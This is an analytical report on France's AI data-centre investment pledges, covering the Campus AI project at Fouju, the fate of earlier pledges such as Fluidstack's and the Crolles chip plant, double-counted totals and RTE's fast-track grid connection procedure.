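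The developers considered 55 sites around France. According to Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025), the venture's file for the public, most lacked either enough land or a fast grid connection that RTE could enlarge in stages. Fouju offered about 70 hectares next to two 400,000-volt lines, with fibre-optic cables along the nearby motorway. A waste centre, a high-speed railway and a planned prison border the site, so few homes are close by.

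Farmers still worked the land, but regional planners had marked it for business use long before Campus AI. A 2018 plan would have put warehouses there. The neighbouring village of Crisenoy had opposed warehouses for years, and some residents pointed out that this was why the land was still available.

In autumn 2025, early in the project, the authorities interrupted a public inquiry into changing Fouju's local plan because a wildlife survey had found the corn bunting, a protected bird. The developers altered the site's boundaries and the process restarted in November, according to *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), the report by the two independent guarantors who oversaw the main consultation.

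### The four owners and the public money

MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor backed by the emirate's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, presumably contributes mainly capital. Nvidia is the technology partner and the expected supplier of chips. Mistral is an owner and, since 1 June 2026, also the first customer. Bpifrance represents French interests in the venture and is owned by the French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. SOCOTEC (2026), an inspection and engineering company working on the site, names the same four owners.

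The size of each partner's stake is not public. The developers' file describes Bpifrance as a "significant" shareholder but gives no percentages. Some participants in the consultation objected that foreign shareholders held the majority, which is plausible given MGX's financial weight but unconfirmed.

The amount of French public money is unknown for the same reason. According to the file, the venture will raise the whole investment from its shareholders, further fundraising at key stages and bank loans. The file lists no state grant, so the direct public contribution would be whatever Bpifrance pays for its shares. For example, if banks lent 70% of the €8 billion first phase, the shareholders would have to provide €2.4 billion, and every 10% of the shares would cost Bpifrance €240 million.

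That would be a large investment for a public bank but a small part of the campus. The figure leaves out indirect help, such as work on the grid. Participants asked who would pay for the electrical infrastructure, and Durand and Gillard listed this among the points that still needed clarifying. They noted that Campus AI had not asked for a lower tariff for using the grid.

### What the €8 billion and the €50 billion refer to

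The published sums for Campus AI range from €7.5 billion to €50 billion, mainly because they cover different things.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| about €7.5 billion | a second site, announced in June 2026 |
| about €8 billion | the first phase at Fouju, with three data centres |
| €30 billion to €50 billion | the whole Fouju campus, as the developers estimated it during the consultation |
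| about €50 billion | the whole Fouju campus, including servers and chips, in the developers' file |

Before the consultation, the public-debate commission asked for a clearer total because the announced costs ranged from €15 billion to €50 billion. The developers narrowed the range, but their lowest and highest figures still differed by €20 billion.

Chips could account for much of this gap. The regional environmental authority expects the finished campus to draw about 850 MW, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026. At that size, €30 billion works out to about €35 billion per gigawatt, close to Nebius's cost at Béthune, and €50 billion to about €59 billion per gigawatt, close to Stargate's in the United States. Both of those projects' costs include the computers.

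The first phase fits the same pattern. If the planned 11 data centres are of similar size, three of them would draw about 230 MW:

€8 billion ÷ 0.23 GW ≈ €35 billion per gigawatt

So the €8 billion probably includes most of the computers. Durand and Gillard assign half of it to the three data centres and their computers, and half to the training and support building and a temporary substation. But €4 billion is far too much for a modest training building and a substation. The split is more likely between construction and computers, and the report may have garbled it.

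According to the developers' file, the €50 billion is to come from Campus AI, data-centre operators, and French, European and international cloud and AI companies. Most of these investors have yet to be named, so the figure is largely a forecast of what future customers will spend. Saint-Martin, in *Centre de données à Fouju*, a question to the government in January 2026, wrongly attributed the entire sum to an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund.

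### The consultation of autumn 2025

Campus AI and RTE asked for a public consultation in July 2025, although French law did not require one for a data centre. The public-debate commission (CNDP) appointed Nathalie Durand and François Gillard as guarantors in its *Décision n° 2025/119 / CAMPUS IA / 1* (2025). The consultation ran from 13 October to 23 November.

The guarantors counted about 550 participants but called the turnout moderate. Their list of events includes an evening in Fouju for the new Beaujolais that drew 150 people, more than the 135 at the best-attended formal meeting. Participants broadly agreed that France needed digital sovereignty and AI skills, but disagreed about whether this project would provide either.

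**Energy.** Residents asked how the developers had arrived at 1,400 MW, and one asked why a connection of that size should not go to factories that want to replace fossil fuels with electricity. The campus could draw at most 1,400 MW, roughly the output of one large reactor, although GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, a petition by the environmental federation France Nature Environnement, equates its consumption with the output of an entire nuclear power station. At the environmental authority's figure of 850 MW, the campus would use about 7.4 TWh a year, equal to 8% of France's net electricity exports in 2024. At 1,400 MW, the share would be 14%.

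AFP, by contrast, gave too low a number of homes when it compared 850 MW with the consumption of 200,000 French homes. Each home would have to use 37,000 kilowatt-hours a year, several times the normal amount. At normal usage, 850 MW equals the consumption of well over a million homes.

The developers replied that France has plenty of low-carbon electricity, and their file cites the country's surplus for export. One participant called this a bet, because nobody yet knows how many reactors France will have in 2040 or 2050. The surplus answers the concern well for the first phase, due in 2028, but less well for buildings meant to last 30 years.

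**Water and pollution.** The first three data centres would use dry cooling, a closed system that takes no groundwater but needs more electricity and careful soundproofing. Some participants doubted that air could cool densely packed AI chips. The developers have not settled on a cooling system for the second phase, which might use recycled waste water in an open or closed circuit. The local environmental group FNE 77 worries more about the site's 613 backup generators, which need regular testing, and about "forever chemicals" escaping from 680 cooling units.

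The developers proposed sending waste heat to the prison, greenhouses or the heating network at Melun, the nearest town. In June 2026 Fouju's mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, acknowledged there was no plan to reuse all of it.

Participants in the consultation asked why the campus had to go on farmland rather than on land that was already built over, such as a former EDF power station elsewhere in the area. The developers answered that the site was already zoned for development and that warehouses would have brought more lorries. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected the fields to stay undeveloped. But the developers had examined 55 sites and presented none outside Fouju during the consultation, so residents could not judge whether a brownfield site would have worked.

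Fouju, which has an annual budget of €650,000, expects millions of euros a year in tax from the campus, but Crisenoy will bear more of the nuisance. The buildings, up to 20 metres high, would stand about 700 metres from Crisenoy and nearly two kilometres or more from Fouju. Crisenoy had already persuaded the prison's planners to limit the prison buildings to about 15 metres.

Some residents objected to the word "campus". The École Polytechnique, a leading engineering school, is a partner but will not move there, and the training building looks tiny on the plans. Durand and Gillard recommended a plainer name, such as "network of data centres", and a permanent committee to monitor whether the developers keep their promises. They also passed on to the state a request for a national moratorium on data centres and a citizens' convention on digital technology.

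In CNDP's *Avis sur la réponse de Campus IA au bilan des garant.e.s* (2026), a letter of 24 April, the guarantors acknowledged the developers' decision to continue and a promise to communicate more about the project. RTE and Campus AI had already signed the fast-track grid contract on 26 January, with more than two weeks left in a separate consultation on the power connection, which was open only to officials and other stakeholders. The contract did not authorise any building work, but it must have made the consultation look like a formality to sceptical residents.

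### The question in parliament

Saint-Martin, a local deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, had attended the meetings. In January 2026 he told the government that Campus AI would deepen France's dependence on others in the name of sovereignty. He argued that foreign investors supplied most of the money, Nvidia supplied the critical technology, and American cloud companies were waiting to use the site. He dismissed the roles of Bpifrance and Mistral as a way to make this arrangement acceptable. He also asked how France would keep control of the data and whether independent impact studies would follow.

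The education minister, Édouard Geffray, answered on behalf of a colleague. He welcomed the project because the data would be in France, where European law applies, and because French electricity is low-carbon and abundant. He said it was up to the developers to respond to the consultation. They would also have to submit an impact study, and the environmental authority would publish an opinion on it before any permit was granted.

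Geffray's reply addressed the studies but said little about ownership or the dependence on Nvidia. Saint-Martin complained that he still did not know the government's position on campuses of this size.

In *D’invisibles à stratégiques, quelles politiques d’aménagement pour les centres de données ?*, Marquet, a researcher at the engineering school Mines Paris, uses Fouju as one of three cases and concludes that France has a policy for attracting data centres but no plan for where they should go. The Fouju case only partly supports this conclusion. The region had zoned the land for business, and RTE steers large users towards suitable parts of the grid. But the region had not drawn up its plan with a 1.4 GW campus in mind, and the public debate began only after the developers had chosen the site.

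### Permits, excavations and legal challenges

The administrative work moved quickly in 2026. A public inquiry ran from 30 April to 30 May. The local authorities approved the change to Fouju's plan on 23 July, the prefect issued the environmental permits on 29 July, and the first phase received its building permit on 28 August.

The Fouju campus had no building permit when Business France described it as "currently under construction" on 1 June. The agency may have been referring to the archaeological excavation of 15 hectares, which had started in May and was due to continue until the end of 2026.

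The local timeline lists September 2026 as the start of work on the first phase, but the heading for that work is dated 2027–2028. Both can be right if crews prepare the ground in 2026 and build the data centres afterwards. That would leave little more than a year for the main construction, because the first phase is due in early 2028.

Opponents have also gone to court. On 9 October, Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), a pseudonymous column hostile to the protesters, counted five legal challenges, four of them new. Two weeks later, Blot's *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données* put the total at six. Under French law a challenge does not automatically halt construction, so Atlantico's talk of paralysis is premature. A challenge can still slow a project, because banks may hesitate to lend against a permit that a court could annul.

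### The second site

The June announcement raised Campus AI's target to as much as 3 GW across France. Fouju would provide up to 1.4 GW, leaving about 1.6 GW for other sites. The €7.5 billion second site probably would not supply all of that, because it would then cost only €4.7 billion per gigawatt, a third less than Escaudain, where the price excludes chips. The money is more likely to cover a smaller campus or the first phase of a large one.

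On 1 June the partners called the choice of this site "imminent". It is unclear whether they have named it since. They would then need to secure the land, a grid contract and permits, which took about 15 months at Fouju after the public launch. Even if they chose a site before the end of 2026 and matched that pace, construction would be unlikely to begin before 2028.

### Who controls the campus

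Campus AI would operate more like a landlord than a cloud company. It plans to buy the land from the local authority, install the electricity, fibre and roads, and charge tenants for power, security and maintenance. The environmental permits list three companies, Campus AI SPV1, SPV2 and SPV4, as operators of the first three data centres. This structure would allow banks to lend against each building separately.

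Ownership could be split among more parties in the second phase, when French, European or other international operators may rent or buy space. Bpifrance's stake in Campus AI would not automatically give it a say over buildings sold to others.

Mistral has secured up to 200 MW of the campus's capacity. That could fill most of the first phase, if Mistral and the environmental authority measure capacity in the same way, but less than a quarter of the finished campus. Having Mistral as a customer makes the project easier to finance. But Mistral is also a part-owner and a young company, so the campus would suffer if Mistral's business did badly. Nvidia would gain from a successful campus through both its stake and its chip sales.

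The developers and their critics mean different things by "sovereignty". The file promises a "sovereign cloud" under the agreement with the Emirates, meaning that data would be stored in France rather than abroad. Geffray made a similar point when he stressed European law. Saint-Martin and many residents instead asked who owns the site and who makes its equipment. Durand and Gillard advised the developers to separate claims about security and resilience from those about sovereignty, and to explain how they would protect data from foreign law.

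Running Mistral's own models at Fouju would protect users from an order like the American one against Anthropic in June 2026. But Mistral would still depend on Nvidia for new chips. The American government could restrict those too, and Bpifrance could not stop it as a shareholder.

Bpifrance could have more influence over who uses the rest of the campus and who may buy MGX's shares. The developers' file promises the state "direct influence" through the bank but does not specify whether Bpifrance can veto a tenant or a share sale. Veto rights would matter more than the exact size of its stake.

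## What became of earlier pledges

Campus AI began as part of the €109 billion of investment that Macron announced at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Those earlier pledges are the best available guide to how the €93 billion may turn out, because most of the money was for the same kind of project and some companies have had time to make progress or give up.

### The €109 billion of February 2025

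In his summit speech, which Vie publique reproduces, Macron described the €109 billion as "confirmed" private investment from France and abroad. Sixteen months later, he also called the €93 billion "confirmed". But the €109 billion combined very different promises, and up to €80 billion of it came from three investors.

| Investor | Pledge in February 2025 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | €30 billion to €50 billion | permits for a first phase of about €8 billion at Fouju |
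| Brookfield | €20 billion | Cambrai planned, with work due to start in 2026; Escaudain in preparation |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion for a first phase | abandoned in March 2026 |
| Digital Realty | up to €6 billion | by May 2025, one €300 million site under construction and a €2 billion campus with a building permit |

*France is close to attract massive investments in data centers* (Bruno, 2025) gives the range for MGX, and the other amounts come from a list that Stargardter compiled from the companies and the president's office. The list also includes $5 billion from the American investment firm Apollo for AI-related energy projects and about €750 million from the data-centre company Equinix. Capacity's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* adds €3 billion from the French telecoms group Iliad. Amazon appears with €1.2 billion that it had already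 pledged at Choose France in May 2024.

These items total about €96 billion if the Emirati pledge is counted as €50 billion, and €76 billion if it is counted as €30 billion. Macron's total probably used the higher figure, because the lower one would leave €33 billion to come from companies missing from the published lists.

Fouju's first phase and Digital Realty's two projects total a little over €10 billion, or about a tenth of the €109 billion. Fluidstack withdrew roughly the same amount. Most of the remaining four-fifths either had no building permit or had made no progress that the public could check. In December 2026 the pledges were only 22 months old, which is early for projects of this size, so the small share doesn't prove failure, but it does show that "confirmed" meant little in February 2025.

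### Eleven companies out of thirteen

The government's own figures look much better. According to Business France (2026), 13 companies announced data-centre investments at the AI Action Summit and Choose France 2025, and 11 of them had secured at least one site a year later. The press kit names neither the 11 nor the other two. A later page gives the share as "more than 75%" and includes a third event in the count of 13, the 2025 summit for French companies.

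The government's score is based on the number of companies, so a firm that promised four campuses passes as soon as it has land for one. The American warehouse developer Prologis would presumably pass. In May 2025 it planned four data-centre projects around Paris with a total of 584 MW, according to the French Foreign Ministry (2025). It had secured 184 MW in France, less than a third of that total, and did not expect all the projects to be running before 2035.

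Securing a site is also only the second of the seven steps from announcement to operation. The developer still needs a grid contract, permits, money and a building, and even RTE's fast-track connection takes three or four years. A company that secured its site in early 2026 could hardly be running a large campus before 2029. Fluidstack left even after the local authority had selected it for the site at Bosquel.

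Finding land has not been the main obstacle. By June 2026 the state had identified 63 suitable sites and its task force was helping 56 companies, which is a reasonable result for the first year. A count of signed grid contracts, building permits and tenants would be a much better guide to how many data centres France will get.

### 6 GW or 15 GW of secured power

The press kit also contains two incompatible figures for the electrical capacity that data-centre developers have secured. In the French edition, Choose France (2026), the figure is 6 GW by the end of 2025 on one page and 15 GW by the same date in an almost identical sentence on the next. The English edition also has both figures, 6 GW "to date" and 15 GW "since the end of 2025", so the conflict is not a translation error.

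RTE does not seem to have published a figure that resolves the discrepancy. The 15 GW may include early reservations or requests, while the 6 GW covers only firmer agreements. But neither edition makes that distinction, and both figures refer to data-centre projects in general. Alternatively, an editor may have updated one passage and missed the other.

The lower figure, 6 GW, is easier to reconcile with the known projects. The initial capacities of the five fast-track sites add up to 3.8 GW, which leaves 2.2 GW for Cambrai, Béthune and smaller campuses. The higher figure, 15 GW, would be ten times France's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and about 50% more than the 9.9 GW of long-term targets behind the 2026 announcements, many of which still lacked a site. Until the government explains the difference, 6 GW is the safer number. Even the 6 GW is power that developers may draw in future,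 and most of them have not yet built anything that could use it.

### Fluidstack's supercomputer

In February 2025 César Maklary, co-founder of the small company Fluidstack, signed a memorandum of understanding with two French ministers, Éric Lombard and Marc Ferracci, for one of the world's largest low-carbon AI supercomputers. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reports that the €10 billion first phase was to start operating in 2026. Fluidstack had "strong interest" from financial partners, but this did not commit them to lend.

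A month later, Fluidstack planned a second project with the French data-centre company Eclairion, a supercomputer for Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 kilometres south of Paris, according to *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Build Europe’s Largest AI Supercomputer for Mistral AI* (2025).

Fluidstack pulled out of both French data centre projects in March 2026. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, attributes the decision to larger contracts in the United States. The biggest was a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic in New York and Texas. Fluidstack was also working with the American companies Cipher Digital and TeraWulf on Google-backed sites. *Fluidstack withdraws from France AI factory as it prioritises the US* (Kavanagh, 2026) also links the withdrawal to the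 American market.

Bosquel had a large site and a place in RTE's fast-track grid procedure, but it lacked a publicly known customer. Fluidstack had a French customer at Bruyères-le-Châtel but left when an American one offered far more work. SoftBank is also building for OpenAI in the United States and could face the same choice.

Fluidstack's size should have been a warning, because the first phase in France would have cost more than the company was worth. At the time of the withdrawal, it was reportedly seeking about $700 million at a valuation of roughly $7 billion (€6 billion). A developer can build beyond its own means if tenants and lenders cover most of the cost, but it then has to build where the tenants are.

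A gigawatt at Bosquel in 2026 was never realistic, because RTE's fast-track procedure is meant to connect sites by 2028 or 2029. Baxtel lists the project as cancelled before construction.

The state seems to have lost little money, as there is no sign that it had paid Fluidstack any subsidy. It did lose about a year, during which a scarce grid allocation was tied to a company that would not use it. Within about ten weeks SoftBank, a far richer developer, had announced its own project at Bosquel, which suggests that a good site can survive the loss of its investor. But the promised opening slipped from 2026 to 2028, and SoftBank's plan is also still only a pledge.

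### The GlobalFoundries plant at Crolles

The second failure is a chip factory involving public money. In 2022 the Franco-Italian company STMicroelectronics (ST) and the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries agreed to build a plant beside ST's existing one at Crolles, near Grenoble. ST expected the new plant to reach its full capacity of up to 620,000 wafers a year by 2026. Wafers are the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. GlobalFoundries would get about 58% of the output and ST 42%.

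*Le soutien à la filière des semi-conducteurs* (2026), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, gives the fullest account of the Liberty project. Liberty was central to a promise to double French chip production by 2028, and accounted for a third of all public support granted to the French chip industry since 2018.

| Company | Planned investment | Subsidy granted | Subsidy paid |
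|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | €4.33 billion | €1.84 billion | nothing by November 2025 |
| STMicroelectronics | €3.13 billion | €1.05 billion | €574 million by June 2025 |
| Total | €7.45 billion | €2.90 billion | €574 million |

GlobalFoundries was supposed to start investing at Crolles in 2023 and finish in 2027, but by early November 2025 it had spent nothing there. Clarke's *ST, GloFo suspend plan for joint wafer fab, say reports* had already cited reports that the partners had shelved the plan. ST has continued to invest in its own part.

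Bloomberg wrote in June that the GlobalFoundries investment never progressed "despite substantial public subsidies", which is easy to misread as saying that the company received the money. France offered GlobalFoundries €1.84 billion, but the state releases the money only as each company invests, so it paid GlobalFoundries nothing and the €574 million went to ST.

The auditors suggest two reasons for the delay. Demand for chips for cars and industrial machines, which Crolles was meant to supply, had weakened since 2023, and the growth of AI had shifted demand towards more advanced chips. The weak market may explain why GlobalFoundries waited in France, but not why it invested elsewhere first. The company announced $16 billion for the United States in June 2025 and €1 billion for Dresden, in Germany, that October, and did not mention Liberty in its recent statements.

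The auditors' main criticism is that France granted each company a separate subsidy, so ST can collect its share even if its partner never builds. For a similar project, Germany promised €5 billion to a single company that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had set up with Infineon, Bosch and NXP, so it could make payment depend on the whole plant. The French contract lets the state recover money if the plant is more profitable than expected, but that clause does not cover the case where half the plant is never built.

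The state had also skipped checks that French law requires. The socio-economic assessment was incomplete, and nobody carried out the independent second review that is compulsory when public support exceeds €100 million. A proper review could have covered what would happen if one partner withdrew, though it might not have predicted the downturn in the chip market.

France kept its €1.84 billion but may not get what it paid ST to help deliver. GlobalFoundries' share of the output was about 360,000 wafers a year. The national target of raising chip production capacity by 90% by 2030 depends mainly on Liberty. The economy ministry now has to revise the criteria for judging its electronics strategy.

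The contract between the French state and STMicroelectronics is still not public. In July 2026 the Green deputy Iordanoff (2026), in *Communication du contrat entre l'État et l'entreprise STMicroelectronics*, asked the economy minister why, given that the commission on access to administrative documents had supported publication in February 2024. He added that the 1,000 jobs promised in return for the aid were in doubt and that there was talk of redundancies.

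### How many projects companies complete

There appears to be no independent audit of Choose France as a whole. The Cour des comptes examined chip subsidies, not the summit, and the 2025 parliamentary inquiry asked Business France about its methods but did not produce a completion rate. The most detailed count is in the government's own press kit for the 2021 summit.

| Outcome by June 2021 | Projects | Value |
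|---|---|---|
| Completed | 20 | €2.3 billion |
| Under way | 14 | €4.2 billion |
| Abandoned | 1 | €9 million |
| Total for the first three summits | 36 | €6.5 billion |

This is a good record. Only one small project was abandoned, and the government says more than 11,000 jobs were created. But the three outcomes add up to 35 projects, which leaves one unaccounted for. Companies had completed only 35% of the projects by value. The total value is also €2 billion higher than the €4.5 billion in the official series for those years. The shipping group MSC was spending that same amount on two cruise ships, which the later series probably left out.

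Many of the completed projects were also easy to complete. They included Mars's €120 million of spending across eight sites, a new production line at a Procter & Gamble factory, and McKinsey's hiring of 100 to 120 people a year. Companies that already operate in France can do these things within a normal budget. The record is therefore little guide to whether a developer will find tenants, lenders and a grid connection for a €10 billion campus.

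The government does not seem to have repeated the exercise for later summits, including the one where the GlobalFoundries plant was announced. Its press kits contain an indirect clue, though. The French Foreign Ministry's map of announcements from 2018 to 2024 shows the plant, but the Business France map a year later does not. The later map also omits several other companies, including the battery maker Skeleton Technologies, the plastics recycler Loop Industries, the hyperloop developer TransPod and Equinix.

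A project missing from the newer map may still be going ahead, because the map leaves out announcements without a fixed location and Business France gives no reasons for individual changes. Equinix, for example, may have been cut just to save space. Still, whoever drew the map apparently updated it, while nobody updated the yearly totals.

National investment statistics can't fill the gap, because they record decisions rather than results. In March 2025 Tardieu told the Assemblée nationale that Business France counted the jobs expected over three years. Its review for 2025 instead counts every job that a company announces at the start of a project. Business France says the new method measures France's attractiveness more precisely, which may be true, but it also moves the figure further from the number of jobs people hold.

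Officials can fairly reply that large projects take years and that an early count would make healthy ones look like failures. But favourable examples, like those Lescure gave parliament in June, are easy to pick. The 2021 count shows that the government can sort projects into completed, under way and abandoned, and it could do the same for the more than 190 announcements made between 2021 and 2025.

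### Pledges that count more than once

Some outlets reported about €20 billion in pledges at Choose France 2025, while others reported €40.8 billion. Both figures are right, but the larger one includes three announcements that carried out promises made at the AI Action Summit three months earlier: €10 billion from Brookfield, €8.5 billion from MGX and its partners, and €2.3 billion from Digital Realty. These total €20.8 billion, leaving €20 billion of new money.

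The government disclosed this overlap at the time, and announcing a project again is reasonable when it has gained a site or a permit, as Digital Realty's had. But adding up the totals from each event counts the repeated projects twice, because Business France's €88 billion for the first eight summits includes the full €40.8 billion.

For the three big events of 2025 and 2026, the simple sum in billions of euros is:

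109 + 40.8 + 93 = 242.8

Removing the €20.8 billion overlap brings the total to €222 billion, and removing Fluidstack's abandoned project as well brings it to €212 billion. The €7.5 billion for MGX's second site may also be counted twice. The French-Emirati agreement behind Campus AI already provided for up to €50 billion, and Macron's €109 billion probably included all of it. If the second site falls under that agreement, the total drops to about €204 billion.

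Brookfield's increase from €20 billion to €30 billion may not be entirely new either. In May 2025, the €20 billion partnership included Cambrai and two unnamed sites in northern France, with a combined target of more than 2 GW. The €30 billion of 2026 covers only Cambrai and Escaudain, which total about 1.7 GW. If Escaudain was one of the unnamed sites, some of the extra €10 billion is a higher price for capacity Brookfield had already promised.

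Smaller pledges also reappear in later totals. Amazon's €1.2 billion, pledged at the 2024 summit, was counted again in the €109 billion. French companies have had their own summits, in November 2025 and November 2026, and most of the projects at the second were not new. A site can be counted twice when its investor changes. Fluidstack's pledge for the business park at Bosquel made up €10 billion of the 2025 total. SoftBank's pledge for the same park makes up about €14.5 billion of the 2026 total, based on SoftBank's average cost. Together the two pledges come to nearly €25 billion, although the park has room for only one campus.

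## What the French state supplies: sites, electricity and faster permits

The French state supports the data-centre pledges mainly by finding land, moving favoured projects ahead in the queue for electricity and speeding up permits. SoftBank could replace Fluidstack at Bosquel within about ten weeks because the site still had its gigawatt of grid capacity. The state puts in little money apart from Bpifrance's stake in Campus AI and some relief on taxes and grid charges. But its help takes away things that other people also want, including grid capacity, farmland and local councils' control over what gets built.

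### Land near a power line

Macron's data-centre task force helps developers find sites and deal with the authorities. The Directorate General for Enterprise runs it with Business France and RTE. Each of the 63 sites on its list had to have enough space, enough grid capacity and what Business France calls local acceptability. Space and grid capacity are easy to measure, but local acceptability is mostly a guess until residents have seen a plan, as the legal challenges at Fouju show.

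The Paris region already has 151 of the country's 300 data centres and 64% of their electrical capacity, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026). Institut Paris Region, the regional planning agency, estimates that capacity there could reach 6.5 to 8 GW by 2040, as reported in Raby's *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l’équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires en Île-de-France* (2026). RTE (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, six data centres in the region drew power directly from the high-voltage grid, about 50 more were being connected and about 30 were under study. This crowding is a good reason to steer the largest campuses towards Hauts-de-France.

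EDF is a useful landowner because old power stations stand next to strong transmission lines. BeBeez's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026) reports that in June EDF chose SoftBank to develop its former power station at Bouchain and the French company Eclairion to develop another. The old EDF plant at Montereau, south-east of Paris, is also a data-centre site. In November EDF was about to create a land unit, mainly to prepare old fossil-fuel plants for data centres, according to La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026). EDF has a commercial interest in this because a data centre on its land can pay rent and buy its electricity for decades.

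French law gives developers little reason to choose old industrial land over farmland. *Plug Baby Plug* (2026), a report the government commissioned from the Groupe de travail numérique sur l’électrification des usages, a working group chaired by industry representatives, notes that both kinds of land require the same environmental procedure. On old industrial land it sometimes takes longer because of leftover pollution. The group wants tax incentives and shorter procedures for these sites. It also wants the state to find another round of "turnkey" land, which suggests that the 63 sites are not all ready to build on.

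### The fast-track connection, step by step

A campus of several hundred megawatts usually has to connect to the 400-kilovolt (kV) lines, the highest-voltage part of the French grid. A dedicated 400 kV substation can take five to seven years to build, according to the working group. In the most congested parts of the Paris region, developers wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than they need for permits and construction (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*). RTE's fast track is meant to cut the connection wait to three or four years at a few chosen sites.

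France's energy regulator, the Commission de régulation de l'énergie (CRE), approved the procedure in May 2025. CRE's *Délibération N°2025-120* (2025) sets out how it works:

1. The land manager confirms that several dozen hectares are available, and RTE confirms that the 400 kV grid nearby can quickly deliver a lot of power without restrictions. The state then selects the site.
2. RTE publishes the site's details and, at the state's request, sets aside capacity for nine months. It can add up to three months if the choice of developer takes longer.
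3. The land manager chooses a developer, with or without a competition. In a competition, every candidate has to provide a bank guarantee worth 10% of the cost of extending the grid to the site.
4. The winner signs a connection commitment and pays 30% of the total connection cost. RTE can then start studies and order equipment early.
5. The developer has at most 16 months to get a building permit. Once it has one, it pays another 60% and signs the full connection agreement.
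6. The developer pays the last 10% when the connection is ready.

If the developer misses the permit deadline, RTE sends a formal warning and then ends the project. The capacity goes back to other users unless the state asks RTE to hold it for a new developer. A rule like this would explain how Bosquel kept its allocation when Fluidstack left. The regulator also asked RTE to allow for permit delays that aren't the developer's fault, which is fair but makes the deadline less strict than it appears.

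Campus AI, for example, had until late May 2027 to get a permit for Fouju, if the deadline ran from its contract of 26 January 2026. The first phase got its permit on 28 August 2026, about nine months early.

The developer pays for the lines and equipment that link its campus to the grid. It also pays a "capacity" charge, which covers any extra operating cost RTE incurs by guaranteeing full power before it has strengthened the grid upstream. Companies that RTE consulted wanted this charge to be based on objective costs, and the regulator left the method for a later decision. The upstream reinforcement itself is not on the list of items billed to the developer, so RTE would normally recover that cost through the tariff that all grid users pay.

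The government asked RTE to start with five sites:

| Site | Region | Initial capacity | Type of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Bosquel | Hauts-de-France | 1,000 MW | business park |
| Escaudain | Hauts-de-France | 700 MW | former steelworks |
| Port of Dunkirk | Hauts-de-France | 700 MW | port land |
| Fouju | Paris region | 700 MW | farmland zoned for business |
| Montereau | Paris region | 700 MW | former EDF power station |

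The fast-track list covers little more than half of SoftBank's first phase. Bosquel and Dunkirk together have 1.7 GW of initial fast-track capacity, against the 3.1 GW SoftBank plans by 2031, and Bouchain is not on the list. Some of the remaining 1.4 GW could come from later stages at the same sites, but RTE would have to connect the rest without the fast track.

Even the 700 MW at Dunkirk may not be for SoftBank. RTE (2026) did its preliminary fast-track study for port land at Bourbourg, but SoftBank's campus is at neighbouring Loon-Plage, and the port was running a separate competition for another data centre. The working group wrote in May that all five sites had found takers, yet the port's competition was still open at the end of the month. Either SoftBank is the taker at Dunkirk or the working group's statement was premature.

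By early 2025, RTE had begun earthworks for a four-year rebuild of the 400 kV network in Dunkirk's industrial zone (RTE, 2025). On that schedule, the work would finish around 2029, two years before SoftBank expects to open Loon-Plage. That leaves some room for delay, though Dunkirk's factories will also use the network.

Large users can now also get a quicker, temporary connection. A ministerial order of 29 April 2026 lets them tap directly into an existing 400 kV line where this does not endanger the grid, according to CRE's *L'énergie du droit* (2026). The working group had proposed a limit of 240 MW for up to three years, with a possible two-year extension, and thought a well-prepared tap could be ready in two to three years. Bosquel's promoters had advertised about 240 MW of early power, so they may have had such a tap in mind. The tap would let SoftBank open part of the campus in 2028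 while RTE builds the permanent connection.

### Phantom projects in the queue

France's grid has a queue because developers can reserve capacity long before they are ready to use it. By November 2025, more than 170 industrial projects had signed connection requests with the grid operator, RTE, for over 30 GW, three times what French industry currently uses. RTE noticed that developers were racing to reserve capacity. Some of it went to projects that were vague or far from ready because they had applied first, while more advanced projects had to wait.

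Data centres account for a large and growing part of the queue. Power reserved for them rose from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to figures from the think tank The Shift Project in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). The 14 GW would be almost half of the queue at that date. It is also close to the 15 GW in the government's press kit, so the 15 GW probably refers to reservations and the kit's 6 GW to something firmer.

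The working group describes the saturation as mainly contractual. The queue is full, but in most of the areas concerned the lines could physically carry more power. RTE (2025) warned that the grid could become physically saturated if RTE fails to invest in time because it cannot tell which industrial projects are genuine. RTE could also waste money on lines to campuses that are never built. Its answer is to give priority to areas where companies confirm their commitment.

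RTE also wants to replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". It consulted users in early 2026 and held workshops with the data-centre industry from May to September. The regulator was due to decide by the end of the year so that the new rules could start in early 2027. By October RTE was also preparing specific plans for the Paris region, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Data centers en Île-de-France*. The new rule should favour developers that have a permit and funding over those that have only announced a project. It could put SoftBank at a disadvantage if "ready" comes to include having a signed tenant.

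UFE, the electricity industry's association, told RTE that connection terms should not depend on the type of client, though it accepted exceptions for essential public services and for special procedures such as the fast track. Prefects, the state's representatives in the regions, already have some power to reorder the connection queue. The *Schema de principe de la demarche de priorisation des raccordements* (2025) sets out a procedure for areas where demand exceeds capacity and at least one project cannot connect within five years. RTE triggers the procedure and the prefect sets the new order.

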